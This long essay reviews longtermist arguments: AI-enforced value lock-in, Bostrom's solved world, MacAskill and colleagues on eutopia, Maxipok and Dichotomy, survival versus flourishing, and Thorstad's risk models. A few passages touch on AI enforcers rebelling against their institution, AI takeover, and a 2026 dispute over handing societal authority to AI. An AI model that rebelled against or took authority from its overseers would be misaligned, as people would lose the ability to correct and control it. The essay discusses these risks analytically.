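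The first claims might come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. An attacker would have to cross light-years to fight someone with a whole star's energy, but a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the light from its launch, giving the defender little warning. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. MacAskill replies that inventors will eventually run out of major inventions, and whichever side has the advantage then will keep it. That is a good reason to expect one side to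 have a permanent advantage, but not to expect that side to be the defenders.

Defence dominance would also protect only borders. The owners of a star could still change their minds or have children who disagreed with them, so the first settlers would also need something like the AI-enforced constitution to make their values last.

### Disagreement, surprises and rebellion

The enforcers might come to disagree with one another. A majority vote among copies removes random errors, but not errors they all make because they have had the same experiences. Consulting the unchanged original should catch most of these shared errors, at least on one planet, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, so a distant colony might wait 200,000 years for a reply. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that colonies could carry identical rules for settling their differences if they met again, though this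 would help only if both sides still accepted the rules.

Unforeseen circumstances are a harder problem, because learning enough to judge a new situation might change the original mind's values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if fresh copies of the mind couldn't agree, the institution could pick a safe but second-best option and avoid the subject in future. It could even ban philosophy or halt technological progress. That would probably work, but a civilisation that halted too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. The reply is therefore only partly convincing for a regime that wants to keep learning, though it is convincing for one willing to stagnate.

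The argument is strongest on rebellion by people. Loyal machines would have replaced the soldiers and police whom plotters need to win over, and any other rebels would face overwhelming force. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

Rebellion by the enforcers themselves would be a failure of alignment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only an easier kind of alignment, because a dominant institution could rely on slow, expensive AI of roughly human ability that it understood well, and ban anything more capable. But it couldn't do this while still competing for dominance, when it might have to use AI that it didn't fully understand. It might then depend on that AI to build the safer replacement.

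MacAskill also expects people to be able to redesign their own minds and choose their descendants' preferences, which he thinks would help values last. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thinks this would lead to instability instead. The technology would allow either, but some people might use it to make their religious faith or party loyalty unshakeable, and they would then have no wish to reverse the change. People who kept altering themselves would have many chances to fix their own values in the same way. Over a long period, fixed minds should become more common unless flexible ones outcompeted them.

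### The same tools in a dystopia

These mechanisms would work equally well for bad goals. Backups and loyal robots would preserve a constitution that required people to worship a dictator just as well as one that protected human rights.

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people care especially about their own happiness and status, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A dictator would be safer with AI designed to serve him than with copies of himself.

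A later dictator might not need a secret police. If the regime could choose what each new generation wanted, the population would sincerely support it. People under a world government would also have no other countries to compare it with. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

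A dystopia might be easier to preserve than a good society, because a tyranny can ban philosophy, while a good society would probably want to keep learning and let its citizens change the law. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. This could prevent a coup while leaving most of the future open. But a majority might vote to abolish the protections, so the founders would have to decide which ones no majority could remove. They would be locking in their own judgement on those matters, and they might be wrong.

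### Life in a solved world

Suppose the founders chose well. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology is about as advanced as it can be, society is well governed, and machines do all the necessary work. He asks what would give people's lives purpose.

Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because people could take up hobbies or spend more time with their children. But many leisure activities are partly a means to something else. People exercise to stay healthy, and a pill might do that better. They study to understand things, and a machine might put the knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might even be better than a parent at bringing up a child. Bostrom calls this wider loss "deep redundancy".

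He suggests several things that could still make such a life good. People could feel great pleasure, have richer experiences than anyone has now, and do things for their own sake. They could set artificial goals, as golfers do when they refuse to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also depend on other people's wishes. If a bride wants her oldest friend to give a speech at her wedding, a machine can't take the friend's place, even if it would give a better speech.

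These answers cover much of ordinary life, and people still play chess decades after computers surpassed them. They don't replace the purpose of a doctor whose patient would otherwise die. But that purpose exists only because someone is ill, and hardly anyone would preserve the illness to give the doctor a purpose. The loss of purpose matters, but it seems too small to make a solved world bad.

### Why a pleasant world might fall far short

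In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a different worry, that everyone might be happy in a world that had lost most of the value it could have had. They describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, there is no war, even animals suffer little, and nature has been restored.

They measure value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one that only 1 in 10,000 possible futures would match, is 1. A future above 0.5 is mostly great, and one above 0.9 is a "eutopia". A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

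Common-sense utopia could fall below 0.5 because of a mistake that its citizens never noticed. For example, they might own conscious digital beings and give them far worse lives than they could have had. If they gave those beings the vote instead, the digital population might grow so fast that it soon controlled society, which would be a disaster if human values are specially important. Citizens might also settle too little of space, or fill it with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship were what mattered. Serious moral mistakes have often gone unnoticed. Many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and factory farms now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year.

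MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how one mistake could lose so much of the future's value. In the model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scored 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would be worth only 0.1.

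The result depends heavily on how the factors combine. The table shows how many futures would be worth at least half as much as the best 1 in 1,000.

| How the five factors combine | Share of futures worth at least half as much as the best |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, each independent of the others | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 13% |
| Averaged, each independent of the others | 69% |

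The factors might well rise and fall together, since a society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be wise about other things. Mostly great futures are common if a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, as it does in an average. The model helps explain what fragility would mean, but it doesn't show that the future is fragile.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument, starting with how value depends on resources. On a linear view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a civilisation that filled all of them would have to use nearly all its resources in one of the best possible ways to come close to the maximum.

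Other views, which put a ceiling on how much good humanity can add, can be just as demanding if they count good and bad things separately. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the floor is −1, and that a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5 while an equal amount of bad scores −0.5. A civilisation of 10²² stars that included one star system that bad would then score at most 0.5, however good the rest were.

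The best argument that common-sense utopia has most of the value of the best feasible future is that few people who could have it for certain would swap it for a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. If they are right to refuse, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.6 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Someone who holds this view can accept that life could be better in many ways but deny that the improvements would matter as much as everything people already had. A linear view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the linear view.

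MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the only plausible theory on which eutopia is easy to reach puts a low ceiling on a future's value, and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that ceiling. On that theory, if happiness and misery across millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one happy star system could raise the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. This is very odd, but no odder than risking everything for a 0.001% chance. The disagreement is mainly about whether a civilisation's value keeps growing in proportion to its size. Anyone who thinks it does should accept that few possible futures would be mostly great, while others can reasonably think that common-sense utopia would be good enough.

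### Agreement and trade

A small target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether people would aim for the best futures in the same way.

Most people with power might come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. Superintelligent advisers could correct their factual mistakes and find better arguments than any philosopher has. People might also become more generous once they were rich enough to have everything they wanted for themselves.

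MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may end when technology lets everyone pursue their final goals directly. If there are objective moral truths, they might seem so alien that people would ignore them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, however long they reflect. The evidence on generosity is also discouraging, since billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, but give away only about $50 billion.

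Trade looks more promising, because it requires only some people to have the right values. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also create beings who have both. AI could make such agreements easier by enforcing contracts that nobody could break.

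Trade works badly between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two groups hold linear views and each wants every galaxy arranged in its own way, they can do little better than divide the galaxies between them. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care pay. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a small share of such threats could cancel most of the future's value.

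Power would also have to be widely shared. If one person in 1,000 held the correct view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have only a 1% chance of including anyone who held it, compared with 63% for an assembly of 1,000. A majority could also shut out a minority by banning something only the minority valued.

MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to 5–10%. The new estimate is a personal judgement that depends on giving linear views a lot of weight. The case for sharing power and preventing threats is stronger, because it holds on most of the moral views that he and Moorhouse consider.

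### Who should decide?

People in the AI industry are already arguing about how much authority to give superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority once it is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less if the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

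Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems decided how to distribute resources. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future.

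Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rival executives of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

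Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less in practice than their language implies. The account of opinion inside Anthropic also relies on unnamed sources, and every company involved has a commercial interest in seeming trustworthy. But Amodei's distinction is much clearer for driving a car than for distributing resources, which is a large part of what governments do. Delegating many separate tasks to AI could also amount to letting it govern, as Kulveit and colleagues warn in their work on gradual disempowerment.

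Whether people could take authority back from an AI matters a great deal. A city that lets driverless cars onto its streets can ban them after an accident, but citizens could not repeal a constitution if the AI enforcing it controlled the army and had orders to prevent repeal.

The dispute is also about what makes a future good. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Those worse decisions would lead to deaths that better ones could have prevented, with no offsetting benefit if self-government is valuable only for its results. But if it is valuable in itself, a society that gave it up could lose much of what mattered even while its members stayed healthy and content.

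## Are futures either very good or very bad?

A healthy, contented society that had given up governing itself would be hard to call either a utopia or a catastrophe. Dichotomy is the claim that such in-between futures are rare, because possible futures cluster into near-best and near-worthless ones. If dichotomy is true, the only way to improve the long-run future is to make catastrophe less likely.

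Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against both Maxipok and Dichotomy, the view that futures divide in this way, but accept that effects on the distant future matter enormously.

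MacAskill and Assadi imagine that new bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But if survival without it is worth 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it 0.95. On these assumptions, the government would be worth having only if it eliminated an extinction risk of more than 5%.

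The general version uses two quantities. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it, counting a catastrophe as zero. An action that changes them from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes total expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

MacAskill and Assadi call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, and the part after it the trajectory impact. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05. Maxipok leaves out trajectory impact, which is safe only if that impact is always small when the stakes are high. If Dichotomy is true, it would be small, because all surviving futures would be worth about the same and nothing anyone does could change *K* by much.

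The example is invented, so it shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer but not how often it does.

### Would surviving societies become good?

One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation would gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the rest escape. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

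They reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could refuse to hear them. His society could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what he happened to want.

Even people with only a weak wish to do good might become more generous as they get richer, provided that their wants for themselves are eventually satisfied. But some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might sincerely want to do good but spend their galaxies on temples to a favourite god.

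A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, argues that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than only to help chickens or cows, should come to agree as they share what they know. This is plausible if they also start with similar assumptions. The argument doesn't cover the dictator, who may not want to do what is right.

### Is a near-best future an easy target?

Dichotomy would also hold if value had a low ceiling, so that almost any surviving civilisation came close to the maximum. For example, the value of a future might be *f*(*W*), where *W* is everyone's total well-being and *f* is a function that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. But the ceiling can't be so low that the present world is already near it, because then a long future would add little.

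Bad futures are a bigger problem for this argument. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system whose resources all go to supporting beings in excruciating pain. Having ten times as many of these beings seems about ten times as bad, even if having ten times as many happy people doesn't seem ten times as good. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, bad futures won't cluster at zero, and making a bad future less terrible could matter a great deal.

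The same asymmetry could undermine the case for human survival. About 10²² star systems are within reach. Suppose happiness around one star is almost enough to reach the ceiling on happiness's total value, while suffering adds up without limit. Then a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10²² that someone would fill all those systems with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation, and following Maxipok would make the expected outcome worse.

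That last step is less convincing, because anyone who puts a ceiling on value to stop tiny probabilities of enormous benefits from deciding everything may well want a floor too. MacAskill and Assadi find a floor very implausible, but it is also hard to accept that a 1 in 10²² chance should settle the matter. Their more modest point, that some terrible futures can be far worse than others, doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities.

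Another objection in the comments on *Against Maxipok* is that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, except where suffering is created as a threat, because beings who would rather be dead could end their lives. This assumes that they would be free to do so. Animals on factory farms aren't, and digital beings might not be either.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

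The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that one use of matter and energy may produce vastly more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of that use "valorium", whatever it turns out to be. If so, a future that made valorium would be excellent, and nearly all others would be worthless by comparison. Their threshold is that the best uses are at least a thousand times as valuable as the average of the other worthwhile ones. This argument doesn't assume moral improvement or a ceiling.

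Human experience gives mixed evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. Both could be true. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is far better than eating ice cream.

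MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. So if the value of experience adds up over time, anyone who prefers the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience, and humans were under no evolutionary pressure to become capable of the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right on this evidence.

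### Dividing the future

Their best objection to Dichotomy applies even if valorium exists. Different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. If a group with 30% of the resources made valorium and the others produced nothing of value, the future would have 30% of its possible value. That share could be any size, and a small change in how space was divided at settlement would change the future's value without averting a catastrophe.

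One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy instead, because the differences would average out. If a million equal groups each had an independent 10% chance of using their resources well, the share used well would almost certainly be between 9.9% and 10.1%, so surviving futures would all be worth about the same. But these groups would descend from one civilisation, and what it did before they separated could affect them all. If its actions raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth. So even if division among many groups made surviving futures alike, people today could still make them all better or worse.

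### Does uncertainty defeat Dichotomy?

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that nobody knows enough to rely on Dichotomy. If you are unsure whether the distribution of futures has two peaks or is spread across the middle, averaging the two possibilities leaves plenty of probability in the middle.

They admit that this is too quick, because the two distributions may involve very different stakes. Suppose you give equal probability to two views: that the best future is worth 1,000 and nearly all others are worth nothing, and that the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a scale that goes up to 1,000, every future under the second view is close to zero, so the combined distribution still has two peaks.

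Whether this rescues Dichotomy depends on how to compare value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. One method treats the best possible outcome as equally valuable on every theory, which removes the difference in stakes. Another treats something familiar, such as stubbing a toe, as equally bad on every theory. The valorium theory then has much higher stakes, but even more extreme theories soon dominate the expected value. If the best use of resources is 100 times more valuable on each successive theory, and each theory is a tenth as likely to be true as the one before, then each adds ten times as much expected value as the last, and the total has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method.

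The argument from uncertainty works well for uncertainty about facts, such as whether societies will converge or divide up space, because value is then on a single scale. It is inconclusive for uncertainty about moral theories. Still, Maxipok holds only if Dichotomy is very likely. If there were only a 20% chance that Dichotomy was false, and a policy would reduce the future's value by 5% in that case, the expected loss would be 1%, enough to cancel the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction.

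People could also defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that only existential catastrophe has lasting effects. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, considers the objection that cave dwellers would have wasted their time trying to improve the far future. He replies that our position is different if society may soon enter a state that lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, the right rule would be to preserve civilisation of any kind. Preventing an AI takeover would then matter much less, because the machines would continue civilisation.

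### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, describes the future with two numbers instead of two clusters. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that no event this century practically guarantees a future of near-zero value. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so they leave it out. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *S* × *F*.

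In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses 80% for survival (*S*) and 10% for flourishing (*F*), which are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, and so would increasing *F* by the same proportion, from 10% to 12.5%. But *S* can rise no further, while raising *F* to 100% would bring the total to 80%. Flourishing could therefore add 72 percentage points, 36 times the 2 points that survival could add.

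In general, the ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), so there is more to gain from flourishing whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The first three rows below use figures from MacAskill and Trammell's work, and the other two apply the same formula to assumptions less favourable to their case.

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value if we survive (*F*) | Possible gain from flourishing, relative to survival |
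|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 times |

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argues that survival is much less likely than MacAskill supposes, and that solving alignment would probably also bring near-optimal flourishing. MacAskill replies that if *F* is 10%, his argument requires only that existential risk is below 90%, though it gets weaker as the risk rises. This answers the objection about survival but not the one about alignment. If a civilisation that aligned its AI could expect 90% of the possible value, there would be more to gain from preventing catastrophe. Alignment alone seems unlikely to achieve that much, because people would still have to decide whose values the AI should serve.

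Survival and flourishing may also be connected. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The averages are the same as before, a 20% risk and a value of 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is the badly run one, so the expected value of its future is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then about a fifth as valuable as the simple model implies.

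Part of the dispute is about what counts as a catastrophe. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong version of Maxipok, a principle Bostrom called at best "a rule of thumb". He is more sympathetic to a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful kinds of lock-in would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and he would count all of those as existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Trammell count a future's value as near zero only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

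Suppose, as in an example from Bentham's Bulldog, that 10% of surviving futures are near-best and the other 90% are worth 1% as much. By MacAskill and Trammell's definition, humanity survives in all of them, and the problem is a lack of flourishing. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, the 90% could be catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. The two sides disagree about what to do only when the loss is too small to count as a catastrophe on either definition, as with the 5% loss from the world government.

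### Can anyone make the future flourish?

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it is probably because the possible gain, however large, is too hard to bring about. Rules about space or the rights of digital beings usually need international agreement, whereas companies and governments can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research on their own. The work might also take too long to influence the first superintelligent systems. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but 10 to 100 times harder to influence, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Their main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, before people did the early research and founded organisations.

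Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, raises a further doubt. A 50% chance that a city council will pass a bill could mean that its members are undecided, or that the mayor has already decided the outcome and you don't know which way. Lobbying is much more useful if the members are undecided. Similarly, a moderate estimate of our chance of flourishing might mean that flourishing is either almost guaranteed or almost impossible, and we don't know which.

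Their model assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance to only about 2%. For a small effort, the gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of success. If *p* is certainly 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. If *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, your overall estimate is still 50%, but *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 in either case, so the expected gain is 64% smaller.

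Moorhouse puts most of his probability on flourishing being very unlikely, and calculates that his uncertainty reduces the expected effect of working on it by about 60%. Uncertainty also reduces the expected effect of working on survival, but by less, so flourishing's advantage over survival falls by about half. That matters more for small efforts than the ratio of 36 suggests, because that ratio compares solving each problem completely. In this model, with *S* at 80% and *F* treated as a 10% chance of a great future, a small effort on flourishing is 4.5 times as valuable as the same effort on survival before accounting for uncertainty, and a little over twice as valuable afterward. Both figures assume that people can shift the odds of survival and flourishing equally easily, and nobody knows whether they can. Moorhouse is cautious about drawing large conclusions from the model.

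The two aims may also differ little in practice. In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user argues that few projects predictably serve one and not the other. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter asks why anyone should aim for a near-best future they will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society they have. Moorhouse hopes both approaches would recommend similar things, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

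That covers much of the work, but some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals have little to do with survival. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Such measures could be harder to agree on than measures against extinction. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, should become permanent.

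## What is a transition bottleneck?

People who believe in a transition bottleneck think the danger around the arrival of superintelligence is temporary. A promise not to end the world would matter most in that case, because a few generations of care could secure a very long future. Writers held versions of this view long before most of the work on AI risk, though they disagreed about what would end the danger.

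### From biology to the precipice

In biology, a population bottleneck is a sharp, temporary fall in a population's size. By the end of the nineteenth century, hunters had killed nearly all northern elephant seals. The species now numbers well over 100,000, but its members are genetically very similar because they all descend from those few survivors. The lasting effect of a bottleneck depends on which individuals survive as well as how many.

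Unlike in a biological bottleneck, the human population might grow throughout a transition bottleneck. It is called a bottleneck because there is a substantial chance that humanity won't survive it, or will survive with no control over its future. Past survival makes the odds look better than they were, because people can look back only on dangers that humanity survived. Biologists face the same problem, since the living populations they study all survived their bottlenecks.

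In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out that the same technology had given humanity the power to destroy itself and to leave the Earth, both within a few centuries. Someone who arrived at a random moment in the planet's 4.5-billion-year history would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in that period. Sagan suspected that species on many worlds might similarly discover laws of nature that let them save or take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations would then limit what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others would perish.

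Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, opens with Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because it would also prevent the lives of all the survivors' descendants. In 2011 he described the present as the "hinge of history", meaning an especially influential time. This differs from Sagan's claim, because a century could be influential without being dangerous if people peacefully settled on institutions that lasted forever. And if every later century were just as bad, a dangerous century would not be unusual.

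In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the present era "the Precipice" and dates it from the first atomic test in 1945. He hopes it will end in "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He also argues that risk as high as his own estimate, one in six over the next century, can't continue for long, since people will either reduce it or fall victim to it. This is correct, but it shows only that the danger must end, and extinction would also end it.

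The "critical phase" that Bostrom described earlier comes closest to a transition bottleneck. One possible reason he mentions for expecting the danger to pass is that a civilisation that survived creating superintelligence would have superintelligent foresight to guide it. This phase could be over in decades, whereas Sagan's perils last for centuries and end when people learn restraint.

### How short, and how safe?

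The claim has three parts: existential risk is high now, the dangerous period is short, and risk afterwards is very low. Any one could be false while the others are true.

The higher the risk, the shorter the period has to be for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

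A risk that sounds very low can still be too high for a long future. If the risk after the period of peril is 0.1% per century, humanity's average future is about 100,000 years, which is shorter than our species has already existed. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters alone at roughly 0.01% per century, so a civilisation confined to the Earth could get its total risk that low only by removing nearly all the danger it creates for itself. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to cut the risk to about 1 in 14 million per century.

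### If the danger never ends

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses a model he credits to Ord and Tom Adamczewski to show how much depends on these assumptions. By "pessimism" he means the view that existential risk is very high, for example 20% per century. He argues that pessimism often makes reducing the risk less important, contrary to what many people assume.

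In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk, *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Since the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

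Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, or *v*/*r* in total. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same half a century as halving a 2% risk. When risk is high, the project is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but another catastrophe will probably follow sooner. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*.

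Pessimism about the risk supports the project even less if the project removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk starts at 2%, but only 0.05*v* if it starts at 20%.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he allows that some of this work may be well worth doing. By these results, if a century contains ten billion lives, a project that removed a millionth of this century's risk would be worth as much as 10,000 lives. A project that removed a trillionth would be worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

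Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries passed, the square of that number, or its cube. Cubic growth, which appears in *High risk, low reward*, could describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed.

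| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes the cut more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so for optimists than for pessimists, because humanity has to survive long enough to enjoy the best centuries. Even a lasting reduction in risk has limited value for pessimists. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a project that somehow cut it by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of *v*, and one that cut it by 90% would be worth 45*v*.

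The growth models leave out a sudden jump in value. Suppose superintelligence makes every century after this one 1,000 times as valuable, while the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 80*v*, mostly because humanity is more likely to reach the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* reasonably rejects endless exponential growth, because income growing at 2.1% a year would exceed $10¹⁰⁰ per person within 110 centuries. That objection doesn't apply to a jump that levels off. Someone who expects a very rapid transformation could therefore value risk reduction highly without believing in a bottleneck, though the resulting civilisation would probably last for only a few centuries.

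### If the danger does end

To model a time of perils, Thorstad keeps the risk at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then lets it fall to a lower level for good. Let *B* be the value of the safe future beyond. By the same sum as before, if post-peril risk is *q*, then *B* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *B*

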